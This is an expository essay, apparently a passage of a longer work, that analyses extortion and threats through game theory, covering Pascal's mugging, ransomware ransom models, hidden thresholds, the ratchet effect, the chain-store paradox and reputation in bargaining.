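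The essay leaves open what happens when the threatener chooses the size of both the threat and the demand, but it suggests that she would not always choose an enormous threat. A larger threat usually costs more to carry out, which worsens the first ratio. Execution costs may therefore limit escalation much as preparation costs do, unless causing extra harm adds no cost.

### Harm that is cheap to enlarge

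Kidnapping ten nurses takes more men and vehicles than kidnapping one, but a gang that has copied the charity's patient files can publish 10,000 names as easily as one. If copying the files cost the gang 5 in total and it demands 10, no finite threshold will protect the charity as long as the files contain enough names.

This kind of threat works best on a target that counts every victim's suffering as its own loss, as the charity does, because its losses grow with each victim. A purely selfish target can lose no more than it has, so no threat will move it if its threshold is higher than that.

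A single act can also harm many separate targets. *Factors of extortion scenarios* imagines that Alice's button takes $1,000 from each of ten people instead of $10,000 from Bob. If the ten retaliate together, threatening one of them is less attractive, because she would gain less but face just as much retaliation. If they don't, she can threaten them one at a time. If she threatens all ten at once, each may refuse to pay, either hoping that the others will or fearing that they won't and that she will press the button anyway. The essay leaves open whether dividing the harm among several targets helps or hurts them. The answer probably depends on how well they can coordinate.

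### Pascal's mugging

It is even easier to claim the ability to do harm than to acquire it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, gave an extreme example in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if refused.

The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, in a tower 7.6 trillion layers high. The fourth arrow makes the number far larger still. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but even if the target's p is one in a trillion trillion, or far less, pH is still much larger than five dollars.

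A target can assign a smaller probability to a wilder claim, but Yudkowsky's concern was that the probability might not shrink fast enough to offset the larger threatened harm. In the best-known formal versions of Occam's razor, a hypothesis loses probability as its shortest description gets longer. Adding one more arrow to the notation for the number of victims makes the description only slightly longer but the number incomparably larger. Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI that reasoned this way, which might let the tiny probability override everything else where a person would laugh at the stranger. He said he had no satisfactory solution.

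*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the threat into a promise and illustrates the danger of revealing a threshold. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal how likely the mugger is to keep a promise, however generous. Pascal answers one in 10 quadrillion. The money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him, so he has revealed that he would hand it over for any promise of more than 10 quadrillion happy days. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, and Pascal gives him the wallet.

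*Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009) compares threatening an agent whose threshold is known to a game in which two people each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would play if they had to go first. A target that announces its threshold is in the first player's position if the adversary can make a larger threat just as easily and believably, because the adversary can then threaten something above the threshold.

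### When low credibility offsets size

A target can resist unlimited exaggeration if its credibility estimate falls at least as fast as the claimed harm grows. Suppose the earlier target assigns threats a credibility of 0.8 up to a harm of 100, and a credibility inversely proportional to the harm beyond that. A threat of 1,000 then has a credibility of 0.08 and an expected harm of 80, the same as a threat of 100. The target will never pay more than 80 − 30 = 50, however large the claimed harm. If the credibility fell only with the square root of the harm, a threat of 10,000 would have a credibility of 0.08 and an expected harm of 800, and the target would be willing to pay up to 770.

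It is often reasonable to assign ordinary threats a much lower probability as the threatened harm grows. Very few gangs could destroy a city, and one that could would probably ask for more than $50,000. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a similar discount for claims about vast numbers of people. Hardly anyone can decide the fate of N others, so a person should start by assuming roughly a one in N chance of being able to. The number of victims then cancels out of the expected harm, so only the threatener's evidence matters.

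Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, doubt that a formula alone can solve the problem. They continue Bostrom's dialogue with a Pascal who refuses to name any odds until he has heard the offer. When pressed, he gives a formula under which the probability falls as fast as the reward grows. The mugger then says that he has many colleagues who will make the same promise, and that their number doubles for each extra day of happiness on offer. This makes Pascal's expected gain infinite. Pascal can choose a steeper formula, but he admits that his only reason would be to keep his wallet.

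Their own solution is that somebody else in the alley might reward Pascal for keeping his wallet, and he has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger keeping his promise. Paying the mugger is then no better than refusing, however large the stakes, just as with the kidnapper who kills as often after payment as without it.

The two probabilities must cancel exactly, a difficulty Yudkowsky had anticipated, because with 3^^^^3 lives at stake the slightest difference between them would decide the matter. Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal has no grounds for thinking either one is larger. They add that the mugger's request makes his claim less credible, because a being with such powers would hardly need a wallet. This is fairly persuasive when the threat depends on magic, but it doesn't help the charity, because a gang that holds a nurse is plainly more likely to kill her if the charity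 refuses.

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) describes an intermediate case, in which the mugger claims no powers and relies on the plausible claim that everyday actions have a tiny chance of affecting humanity's long-term future. Hiller and Hasan accept that their reply works in this case only if the tiny chances on each side balance.

The value of refusal, R, is a limited defense because it is finite. Anyone can make the mugger's claim, so a target that paid once might soon face many strangers asking for five dollars each, but it could never pay them more than it owns. A mugger can therefore still exceed the threshold by naming a large enough number.

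### Many small demands

When extra harm is expensive, a threatener can ask for less and ask more often. To collect 60 from the earlier target in one payment, the threatener needed a threat of 112.5, which cost 12.4. A demand of 10 needs a threat of only 50. If the threatener can use that threat six times, it collects the same 60 and spends 5.5. Strategists call this salami tactics because each demand, like a thin slice, seems too small to fight over.

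Splitting the sum into smaller demands works only if the target judges each demand separately. A target that foresees the whole series knows that refusing the first demand also avoids the other five, which adds 50 to its R. Its threshold for the first demand is then (10 + 80)/0.8 = 112.5, the same as for the whole sum. Even a target that considers only the current demand won't pay anything to avert a harm below 37.5, so the threatener can't keep reducing the threat by making each demand smaller.

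Targets often fail to add up small demands, sometimes because nobody has the job of doing so. Suppose a gang sets up a roadblock and charges the charity's drivers $50 each time they pass. A driver with medicine to deliver sensibly pays, because arguing would take an afternoon and might lead to losing the truck. After 1,000 trips the gang has collected $50,000 without the charity's board ever deciding to pay it, even though the charity once let a truck burn rather than pay the same amount.

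A threatener can also spread small demands over many targets. According to Ryan and colleagues, criminals using older ransomware asked many victims for a fixed sum that nearly anyone could pay, and rarely negotiated because haggling over so little wasn't worth their time. As with the law firms, most of the benefit of one victim's refusal would have gone to others.

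## When does hiding the threshold protect the target?

A threatener that does not know a target's threshold has to guess how much harm to threaten, and it wastes money if it guesses too low or too high. Secrecy protects targets completely when the threatener would lose money on average even with its best guess.

### The threatener's expected profit

Suppose a threatener cannot tell targets apart but knows roughly how common each threshold is, perhaps from the experience of other gangs. Let F(H) be the share of targets with a threshold of H or less, which is also the share that would yield to a threat of H. The expected profit from threatening a target at random is

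F(H)D − c(H) − (1 − F(H))e.

The threatener gets what it demands only from targets that yield. It bears the preparation cost in every case, and the execution cost only when a target refuses.

The formula assumes that the threatener always carries out a refused threat. If the threatener walked away instead, it would save e, but any target that heard about this would find its next threat less credible and have a higher threshold.

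Secrecy deters the threatener if no value of H makes the threat profitable, which means that the share of targets that yield never exceeds (c(H) + e)/(D + e). With a demand of 10 and an execution cost of 5, a threat that costs 4 to prepare is profitable only if more than 60% of targets yield to it. A threatener that knew every threshold could make the same threat only to targets that would yield, earning 6 each time.

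### How preparation costs change the result

Suppose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the demand is 10 and the execution cost is 5. (Only a target that panics has a threshold below 10, since a calm one would not pay 10 to avoid a smaller harm.) A threat of 50 works on half the targets and a threat of 100 works on all of them, so whether secrecy helps depends on how much the harm costs to prepare.

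| Preparation cost | If thresholds are public | If thresholds are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11H | About 91% of targets pay | The threatener makes no threats |
| 0.05H | Everyone pays, after an average threat of 50 | Everyone pays, after a threat of 100 |
| 0.001H² | Everyone pays, after an average threat of 50 | The threatener threatens 75; three quarters pay and one quarter suffer the harm |

When each unit of harm costs 0.11, secrecy protects every target. If thresholds were public, only targets with thresholds above about 91 would be safe, as before. When they are hidden, a threat of 50 brings in 5 on average but costs 5.5 to prepare and an average of 2.5 to carry out, for a loss of 3. A threat of 100 always succeeds, but it costs 11 to prepare and brings in only 10. The threatener loses at least 1 per target however much harm it threatens, so it leaves everyone alone.

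When each unit costs 0.05, secrecy doesn't protect the targets. The threatener doesn't need to know their thresholds, because it can threaten everyone with 100 at a cost of 5 and still earn 5 each time. If it could fit each threat to its target, it would earn 7.5 on average. Hiding thresholds therefore lowers the threatener's earnings by 2.5 per target but saves the targets nothing. It also doubles the average threat, which makes any accident or misunderstanding much worse. Slantchev, in *Military Threats*, similarly concludes that powerful states may have to mobilize far more force than a dispute seems to justify to make their threats work.

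When the cost of preparing a threat rises with the square of the harm, secrecy can hurt the targets. The most profitable threat is 75, which costs about 5.6 to prepare. Three quarters of targets yield to it, and after execution costs, the threatener earns only about 0.6 per target. The other quarter refuse and suffer a harm of 75. With public thresholds, the threatener would threaten each of these targets with just enough harm to make it yield, and nobody would be harmed. Across all targets, the average loss is 10 with public thresholds and about 26 with hidden ones.

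Those averages leave out R, the value of refusal. If a target is certain the threatener will act, a threshold of 90 means it puts R at 80, so it would rather suffer a harm of 75 than pay 10. This choice is right if refusing saves it 80 in later demands. If other threateners never hear about the refusal, the target has suffered a harm of 75 to save 10.

A higher execution cost can lead the threatener to make a larger threat. With the same rising preparation costs and no execution cost, the best threat would be 50, and half the targets would refuse. An execution cost of 5 raises the best threat to 75, because the threatener has more to lose from a refusal. The profit disappears only when the execution cost reaches 10. Heavier sentences for gangs that kill hostages could therefore lead the remaining gangs to make larger threats.

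How well secrecy protects the target also depends on how uncertain the threatener was to begin with. If every threshold lay between 45 and 55, a threat of 55 would work on everyone. Even at 0.11 a unit, it would cost only about 6 and leave a profit of nearly 4. Similarly, a charity gains little by keeping its board's minutes secret if gangs already know roughly how much threatened harm makes similar charities pay.

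Even when secrecy makes threats unprofitable, the threatener may find another way to get what it wants. Slantchev argues that leaders who believe coercing an opponent would take too much effort may go to war instead. A gang that has given up on ransoms might steal the charity's medicine and sell it.

### Sheltering behind stronger targets

When thresholds are hidden, a threatener can't tell weak targets from strong ones. Suppose preparation costs rise with the square of the harm, but one target in ten has a threshold of 150, which is too high for any threat against it to be profitable. The other nine are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The threatener's best threat is now 67.5, but even that loses about 0.4 per target. It therefore threatens no one, so the presence of the strong tenth protects the rest.

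If the strong targets proved their thresholds, the threatener could profit by threatening only the others with 75. The strong targets have no reason to prove their thresholds while everyone is safe. But if they made up only one target in 20, the threatener could make a small profit by threatening everyone with about 71. The strong targets would refuse and suffer the harm, so they would want to prove their thresholds, even though this would make the other targets more profitable to threaten.

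When one target proves its threshold, others sometimes gain a reason to prove theirs. Suppose five charities have thresholds of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and a gang has enough men for one attack a year. Harm costs the gang 0.05 a unit. While all five charities keep their thresholds secret, the gang's best plan is to pick one at random and threaten 100, which earns it 5. If the strongest charity opens its minutes and proves that its threshold is 100, the gang can pick one of the other four at random, threaten only 80 and earn 6. The strongest charity is now safe, but each of the others' chance of being attacked has risen from one in five to one in four.

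| Charities still silent | Threat that works on all of them | Gang's profit | Risk to each silent charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 100 | 5 | 20% |
| 20, 40, 60 and 80 | 80 | 6 | 25% |
| 20, 40 and 60 | 60 | 7 | 33% |
| 20 and 40 | 40 | 8 | 50% |
| 20 only | 20 | 9 | 100% |

At every step, the strongest silent charity can avoid attack by proving its threshold, because the gang would then earn more by attacking one of the others. In the end only the weakest charity is silent, so the gang can infer its threshold. Economists call this unravelling. It has moved the whole burden onto one charity and cut the gang's preparation cost from 5 to 1, without preventing any attacks or reducing the ransom.

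Unravelling depends on the charities competing not to be the easiest target. If the gang could attack all five, the charity with a threshold of 60 would gain nothing by proving it, because the gang would threaten it with 60. The charities might also agree to stay silent, although the strongest would be tempted to break the agreement. Sometimes a charity has no safe way to prove its threshold. For example, it could show that it can easily bear losing a truck by revealing where it keeps its spare medicine, but then the gang would know where to steal next.

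### Why a target cannot simply announce its threshold

Stating a threshold does not prove it. A charity with a threshold of 20 can claim a threshold of 100 as easily as a charity whose threshold really is 100, so the gang has no reason to believe either.

This problem is central to the political scientist James Fearon's theory of war. War is expensive for both sides, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates this with two players dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each player, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30.

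If one state can make a final demand and knows all these figures, it will demand almost $70. As in the ransom examples, the other state will accept, because it gets slightly more than it would expect from war.

Fearon then considers a state that does not know how costly its opponent would find a war. To extend his figures, suppose there is a 60% chance that war would cost the opponent $40, so that it would accept anything above $10, and a 40% chance that war would cost it only $10, so that it would hold out for $40. The opponent would accept a demand of just under $60 in either case. A demand of just under $90 has a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of leading to war, which gives the state about $66 on average. The larger demand is therefore better on average, even though it risks a war that neither side wants.

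The state could ask its opponent how much it would concede, but Fearon shows that the state would learn nothing from the answer if lying carried no penalty. If the state demanded less from opponents that sounded determined, they would all try to sound determined. In his model, the risk of war is therefore the same whether or not the opponent can make an announcement. He concludes that a lack of information cannot explain war by itself. An explanation must also cover what prevents the two sides from sharing what they know. One important obstacle is that each can gain by misrepresenting itself.

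Fearon's main example is the crisis of July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering" from St. Petersburg, since Russia would have reason to sound determined whatever it intended. The German chancellor hid how strongly he supported Austria because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. Fearon thinks this may explain why the British foreign secretary did not see the need for a stronger warning to Germany until 29 July, when it was already harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

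A state can make its statements more believable by accepting a burden or risk that a less determined state would be unwilling to accept, such as mobilizing troops, building weapons or staking its leaders' political future on keeping their word. Determined states are less afraid of war, so actions that create a real risk of war are particularly convincing. Trying to clear up the uncertainty can therefore make war more likely.

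States also hide their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. The Russians refused to compromise because they did not believe Japan would dare to attack. Fearon suggests that states often conceal such advantages because an enemy that knows about them can prepare for them. Like the charity with the spare medicine, a strong target may be unable to prove its strength without weakening itself.

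### Secrets on both sides of a ransomware attack

In Fearon's model, the harm is fixed and the threatener has to guess how much to demand. Many ransomware gangs have the same problem. Ryan and colleagues concluded that imperfect information is crucial to reproducing the negotiations they observed. Since about 2019, many gangs have copied their victims' files as well as locking them and threatened to publish the copies, a tactic security researchers call double extortion.

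Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright (2023), in *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware*, analyze an attack in which each side has a secret. The victim often does not know whether the gang really copied anything, because the gang may have deleted the computer logs. The gang does not know how damaging the files would be, since there may be millions of them in a language it cannot read. The game runs as follows:

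1. Chance determines whether the gang managed to copy the files and whether they are sensitive.
2. The gang decides whether to send evidence of the theft, such as a list of files, and sets a ransom. Evidence costs more to send if the gang has to fake it.
3. The victim pays or refuses, without haggling.

In one of their numerical examples, a victim that refuses to pay spends 3 on recovering its systems. A leak costs it another 4 if the files are sensitive and 2 if they are not. Paying costs 1 in legal fees and similar burdens, on top of the ransom. There is a 50% chance that the gang has copied the files. Faking evidence of this is so expensive that only a gang with the files sends evidence. After seeing it, a victim will pay up to 3 + 4 − 1 = 6 if its files are sensitive and up to 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 if they are not.

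The gang can therefore demand 4 and collect from everyone, or demand 6 and collect only from victims with sensitive files. If two thirds of victims have sensitive files, both demands bring in the same amount on average, and the gang loses the most from not knowing which kind of victim it has. It expects to earn 2.95 from an attack, about 18% less than the 3.62 it would expect if it knew.

If evidence is cheap to fake, gangs without the files send it too, and victims pay less because they can't tell whether the theft is real. A gang can then lose up to 23% because it knows too little about the victim's files. The earlier *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) used real cases to set the values in a simpler model and concluded that this kind of bluffing was the most likely outcome in practice.

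Secrecy can reduce the gang's income without making any victim better off. If fewer than two thirds of the victims have sensitive files, the gang demands 4, and each victim with sensitive files saves 2. If more than two thirds do, the gang demands 6. Victims with sensitive files then pay as much as they would have without secrecy. The others refuse and lose 5 from the leak and the recovery, the same as if they had paid a ransom of 4 and the fees. No victim gains in this second case, at least until lower profits persuade some gangs to give up.

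These percentages come from invented figures and are the largest losses in each example. If nearly every victim is of the same kind, the gang has little left to guess and loses almost nothing. Still, the model gives victims a good reason to follow the authors' advice and keep the value of their files as private as possible. In these examples, secrecy never costs them anything and sometimes saves them money.

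Victims with sensitive files benefit from the existence of victims without them. Meurs and colleagues point out that a company that removes sensitive data from its network also helps other companies, because gangs come to expect less from everyone. The company doesn't receive that benefit itself, so it will probably spend less on security than would be best for society.

### Hidden and visible insurance

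Insurance can raise a company's threshold by covering the losses from refusing, which makes refusal easier, or lower it by reimbursing ransoms, which makes paying easier. Many policies cover both, and gangs search their victims' networks for copies of them.

Perdikakis (2026), in *Ransomware Insurance and Strategic Ransom Demand*, asks whether companies would be better off if gangs could not find their ransomware insurance policies. Suppose refusing would cost a company 100, and the gang could earn 20 by selling the stolen data elsewhere. The gang demands 100 from an uninsured company. A company fully insured against the losses from refusing will pay no more than its insurer will reimburse. If the gang can read the policy, the insurer does best to reimburse ransoms of up to 20. The visible policy then commits the company to paying no more than 20, so the gang demands 20, the same amount it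 could get for the data.

If the gang can't read the policy, the insurer can't influence the demand. Suppose gangs expect policies to reimburse 60. They demand 60, so companies buy 60 of cover, which confirms the gangs' expectation. Any ransom from 20 to 100 can sustain itself in this way. If gangs have an even chance of finding the policy, the range shrinks to between 20 and 60.

Gangs therefore earn at least as much from hidden policies as from visible ones, and usually more. Companies may gain too. A company without insurance would face a demand of 100 if the gang knew it was uninsured, but if policies are hidden, the gang assumes it is insured and demands only 60. This makes going without insurance less dangerous, so an insurer with no competitors has to charge less. In Perdikakis's model, if a single insurer controls the market, companies that can afford the ransom are at least as well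 off with hidden policies as with visible ones, because the insurer would keep all the benefit of visible policies for itself.

The advantage can disappear when companies are short of cash. A gang can't collect 60 from an uninsured company that has only 30, but it may demand 60 if it expects an insurer to pay. Perdikakis finds that hidden insurance can then increase the gangs' income and leave companies worse off than if nobody sold insurance. He suggests a legal limit on how much of a ransom insurers may cover. Gangs could learn the limit without reading anyone's policy, so it would restore some of the commitment lost when policies are hidden.

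### Hiding how long the target will hold out

Sometimes the harm grows with time, as in a siege or a long negotiation, and the target's threshold is the moment it gives up. Biologists call a similar contest between animals the war of attrition. *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard Smith, 1974) considers two animals that display at each other without fighting until one of them leaves. The winner gets the prize, but both are worse off for the time they spent.

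Suppose the prize is a territory worth 10 and each animal loses 1 for every minute it stays. If every animal left after three minutes, one that stayed slightly longer would always win and gain about 7. If every animal were prepared to stay for six minutes, each would lose 6 for an even chance of winning 10, so leaving immediately would be better. No fixed time is stable, because an animal could always do better by choosing a different one.

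Maynard Smith found that the stable pattern is for each animal to choose at random how long to stay, from an exponential distribution. In this example the average is 10 minutes. Many animals leave almost immediately, while about 37% are prepared to stay longer than 10 minutes. An animal that has stayed a long time is just as likely to leave in the next minute as one that has just arrived, so its opponent learns nothing useful by watching it.

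He then argued that an animal should not show how long it intends to stay. If it honestly shows that it will leave after four minutes, its opponent can wait four minutes and take the territory. If it could lie, it would claim to be staying forever, and so would every other animal. Maynard Smith also argued that an honest display of great persistence would not spread through a population, because animals that ignored it would do better against displayers than displayers did against one another. A person who believed the display might leave immediately, so this part of the argument may not apply to people.

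The theory predicts that animals will display with the same intensity until they leave. Maynard Smith cited Simpson's 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish, which agreed fairly well with this prediction. Simpson found no consistent difference between the behavior of winners and losers until close to the end of a contest.

The same reasoning applies to a charity whose nurse is being held hostage. If the gang learns that the board will pay on the tenth day, it has a strong reason to hold the nurse for ten days. If it doesn't know, it may settle for less on the third day, because it has to feed its guards and avoid the police for as long as it holds the nurse.

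Secrecy may not protect the target if both sides already expect it to give in first. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) showed that a war of attrition with private information generally has a range of lopsided equilibria. A visible difference between the two sides can lead them to behave very differently even if it doesn't affect what either stands to gain or lose. If everyone expects charities to give in and gangs to hold out, a charity might have to hold out for a long time before a gang noticed that it was different.

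Holding out also costs the target money every day. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware Negotiation*, model a company whose losses build up while it haggles. Suppose a ransomware attack will cost a company 5 a day for 20 days unless it pays. At the start, the company can save 100 by paying. After eight days it has lost 40 and can save only 60, so the most it would pay has also fallen by 40.

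The gang therefore also has a reason to settle quickly, but neither side knows what the other would accept, and finding out takes time. Zhang and colleagues consider it critical for the victim to keep its reservation price confidential, but they also warn that such uncertainty can prolong negotiations and increase the victim's losses. They propose a way to agree on a price without either side disclosing its limit. Without such a method, a hospital that can't treat patients may lose more during a week of haggling than it saves on the ransom.

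## How does each response to a threat reveal the threshold?

A threatener can look for a target's threshold by making threats and seeing which ones work. Suppose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and the demand is always 10. If the target refuses a threat of 50, its threshold must be between 50 and 100. If it then yields to a threat of 75, the threshold must be between 50 and 75. Each response halves the range, so seven responses narrow it to less than one unit.

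The search can cost more than it earns. A gang would make seven threats, averaging about 67, to find a threshold of 70, and the charity would yield to three of them. If each unit of harm costs 0.11 to prepare and carrying out a refused threat costs 5, the gang spends about 71 and collects 30. It would earn about 2.3 from each further threat of 70, so it would need about 18 more payments to recover its loss. A sensible gang would stop searching as soon as the charity yielded to 75, because it could repeat that threat for a profit of 1.75 each time. Gangs that share news can also split the cost of the search.

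If the gang finds the threshold for two demands, it can work out how the charity would respond to any other combination of harm and demand. Suppose the threshold is a harm of 50 for a demand of 10, and a harm of 100 for a demand of 50. An extra 50 units of harm make the charity willing to pay 40 more, so it must put the threat's credibility at 40/50 = 0.8. At a harm of 50, its expected loss is 0.8 × 50 = 40, but it will pay only 10, so the value of refusal, R, must be 30.

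All this assumes that the charity answers naively, without considering what the gang will do with the answer.

### The ratchet effect

Suppose a gang threatens once a year to burn down the charity's warehouse, which the charity restocks to the same level every spring. The gang can't see inside, but it thinks there is a one in four chance that the warehouse is full. The charity would lose 37.5 if the warehouse is full and 12.5 if it is nearly empty. The threat has a credibility of 0.8, so the charity would pay up to 30 for a full warehouse and up to 10 for a nearly empty one. If the gang could make only one demand, it would ask for 10, which it is sure to get, rather than 30, which would bring in only 7.5 on average.

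Now suppose the gang will come once a year for two years and demands 20 in the first. If that were the only demand, a charity with a full warehouse would pay 20 rather than accept an expected loss of 30. But paying would prove that the warehouse is full, and the gang would demand 30 the next year. If the charity refuses, as a charity with a nearly empty warehouse would, the gang will demand only 10. Refusing costs it an extra 10 this year and saves it 20 next year, so it refuses.

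The charity therefore has an R of 20 even if no other gang hears what it did. Its threshold for a demand of 20 rises from 25 to 50, so it refuses a threat of 37.5. If more years remained, R would be larger, and the gang would get at most 10 in any of them. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because a concession moves the terms in only one direction.

Hwang (2024), in *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference*, reviews earlier models of this effect. In Schmidt's 1993 model, for example, a buyer makes repeated offers to a seller, and a seller with low costs hides that fact until the game is nearly over. In Hwang's model, the game has no end. In every period a proposer makes an offer, which a vetoer accepts or rejects. If the vetoer rejects it, neither side gains anything in that period. Hwang calls a low offer brinkmanship if the proposer makes it even though many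 vetoers would reject it.

In one of his numerical examples, a weak vetoer gains from any offer above 0, a medium one from any above 2, and a strong one from any above 3. The proposer doesn't know which kind it is facing, and the vetoer thinks it equally likely that the proposer can or can't offer 3.

If a weak vetoer accepts a first offer below 3, the proposer learns that it is weak and offers 0 from then on, which the vetoer will accept. If the vetoer refuses, the proposer concludes that it is medium or strong and will offer 3 in every later period if it can. The vetoer values each period at 65% of the one before, so those later offers are worth about 5.6 to it in total, and an even chance of getting them is worth about 2.8. It therefore rejects any first offer below about 2.8.

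Brinkmanship usually fails in this example, because only one vetoer in ten is weak and the rest reject the low offer. Only a proposer that likes risk would try it. A more cautious proposer offers 3 from the start if it can. Hwang cites North Korea's diplomacy and American fights over government shutdowns as examples of brinkmanship often achieving little, but these examples don't test the model.

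Hwang shows that weak vetoers can't hide permanently by always using the same cut-off as strong ones if some proposers can't meet that cut-off. Such a proposer can keep repeating a lower offer until the vetoer believes that nothing better is coming, and a weak vetoer then does better to accept.

A public precondition can solve this problem. For example, a union might announce that its negotiator will discard any wage offer below $10 an hour without reading it. In an extension of the model, the vetoer can set such a floor at the start and can later abolish it but not lower it. If the proposer can probably meet the floor, every kind of vetoer may keep the same floor permanently, and the vetoer may do better on average than without one.

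### The chain-store paradox

The ratchet effect depends on the gang's uncertainty about the warehouse. If everyone knew exactly what the charity stood to lose, the charity might gain nothing by refusing.

*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) illustrates this problem with a chain store that has branches in 20 towns. In each town, a competitor may open a rival shop, and the competitors decide one after another. When one enters, the store can share the market or start a price war that hurts both of them. It seems obvious that the store should fight the first few competitors to frighten off the rest.

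The argument against fighting starts from the 20th and last town. The store has no later competitors to frighten there, so it will share the market, and the last competitor will enter whatever the store has done before. A price war in the 19th town therefore can't change what will happen in the 20th, so the store will share in the 19th too. The same reasoning applies to the 18th town, and so on back to the first. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that even if the store had fought every previous entrant, the next one would still expect it to share.

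The same argument can also be applied to the value of refusal. Suppose the charity will face 20 gangs and then leave the region. Refusing the 20th gang has no reputational benefit because no gangs come after it, so refusing the 19th can't protect the charity from the 20th, and so on back to the first. R is then zero from the beginning, and the one-shot rule gives each threshold.

Selten found this conflict between logic and plausible behavior disturbing, and thought that explaining how people behave would require a theory of limited rationality. Another way to resolve it is to assume that there is no last threat. Milgrom and Roberts show that fighting can then be a stable policy, but so can many other patterns of behavior, and the theory doesn't determine which will occur.

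### Imitating a committed refuser

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found that a little doubt is enough to restore the value of a reputation. In their version, competitors think there is a small chance that the store prefers a price war to sharing the market.

To apply the model to the charity, suppose each of the 20 gangs demands 10 and threatens a harm of 18.75. At a credibility of 0.8, refusing brings an expected harm of 15, so an ordinary charity would pay if this were the only threat. But the gangs think there is a 10% chance that the charity is a committed refuser, one that never pays. Each gang gains as much from a payment as it loses from a refusal, so it makes its threat only if it thinks the chance of refusal is below 50%.

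| Gangs left, including this one | Belief that the charity is committed | Chance that an ordinary charity would refuse | Overall chance of refusal | What the gang does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10% | 100% | 100% | Stays away |
| 4 | 10% | 78% | 80% | Stays away |
| 3 | 10% | 33% | 40% | Makes the threat |
| 2, after one refusal | 25% | 33% | 50% | Either |
| 1, after two refusals | 50% | 0% | 50% | Either |

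The change in belief is easiest to follow with 100 such charities, of which 10 are committed refusers. When three gangs are left, all 10 committed charities refuse, along with 30 of the 90 ordinary ones. The other 60 pay. A gang that sees a refusal knows it is dealing with one of 40 charities, 10 of them committed, so its belief that the charity is committed rises to 25%. If the next gang makes a threat, the 10 committed charities refuse again, and so do 10 of the 30 ordinary ones. The belief rises to 50%. In the final round, the remaining ordinary charities all pay, because they have nothing more to gain from refusing.

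Ordinary charities have to behave unpredictably near the end. If all 90 of them refused the third-last gang, the next gang would learn nothing from a refusal and would not be deterred. If all 90 paid, a refusal would prove that a charity was committed, so every ordinary charity would want to refuse. When a third of them refuse, each is indifferent between refusing and paying, because refusing costs an extra 5 and gives it an even chance of avoiding the next demand of 10.

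While five or more gangs are left, an ordinary charity gains by imitating a committed one. If it paid the first of the 20 gangs, all the others would threaten it. By refusing, it keeps the next 16 away and saves 160. Its threshold against the first gang is therefore at least (10 + 160)/0.8 = 212.5, which is 17 times its one-shot threshold. No gang will discover this threshold by making the usual threat of 18.75, because ordinary and committed charities both refuse it.

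The initial doubt can be much smaller. In Kreps and Wilson's example, even a one in a thousand chance that the store prefers to fight keeps competitors out as long as more than ten towns remain. Patience matters too. Given its figures, the charity would give in to the first gang if it valued each round less than a third as much as the round before.

Milgrom and Roberts reached similar conclusions from a different assumption, that competitors suspect the store may be following a simple rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. Even as this suspicion approaches zero, fighting still has a substantial chance of deterring competitors, but the store hardly ever has to fight. Milgrom and Roberts also found that a reputation is worth more to a firm that expects to use it more often.

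In Kreps and Wilson's model, a reputation for refusing is valuable partly because one payment destroys it. The model assumes that a committed refuser never pays, so a single payment proves that the charity is ordinary, and no later refusal can change the gangs' minds. Kreps and Wilson admit that this assumption favors their result. They also suspect that a theorist could get almost any behavior out of such a model by choosing what the players are uncertain about, and that game theory doesn't help with this choice. Their model shows that R can be large in a finite series of threats, but estimating a real target's R still requires finding out what its threateners suspect.

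### When both sides may be inflexible

A gang may also want a reputation for never backing down. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) studied bargaining in which each side might be an inflexible type that never changes its demand. Levin (2006) gives a simpler version in lecture notes with the same title.

Suppose a gang and a charity are dividing 100, the difference between the lowest ransom the gang would accept and the highest the charity would pay. Each insists on getting 75, and each has a 5% chance of being inflexible. For both, a settlement loses value at a rate of 10% a day. A bargainer who is not inflexible can concede at any time and take the remaining 25.

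An ordinary bargainer loses 2.5 (10% of 25) by waiting another day, but gains an extra 50 if the other side concedes first. Waiting therefore breaks even if the other side has a 5% chance of conceding that day. In equilibrium, both sides concede at this rate.

Each day that a bargainer doesn't concede, its opponent becomes more confident that it never will. The opponent's estimate of that probability rises from 5% at the start to about 22% after 30 days, and reaches 100% after about 60, when every ordinary bargainer would already have conceded. In Maynard Smith's contest between animals, by contrast, an animal that has waited a long time is no less likely to leave than one that has just arrived. Bargainers learn from an opponent's waiting because some opponents will never concede.

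Imitating the inflexible type hurts both sides. An ordinary bargainer expects to get only 25, no more than if it had conceded on the first day, so the delay destroys about half of the 100. Neither side can avoid this loss by admitting that it is flexible. Levin explains that this would amount to accepting defeat, because the other side would then wait for it to concede.

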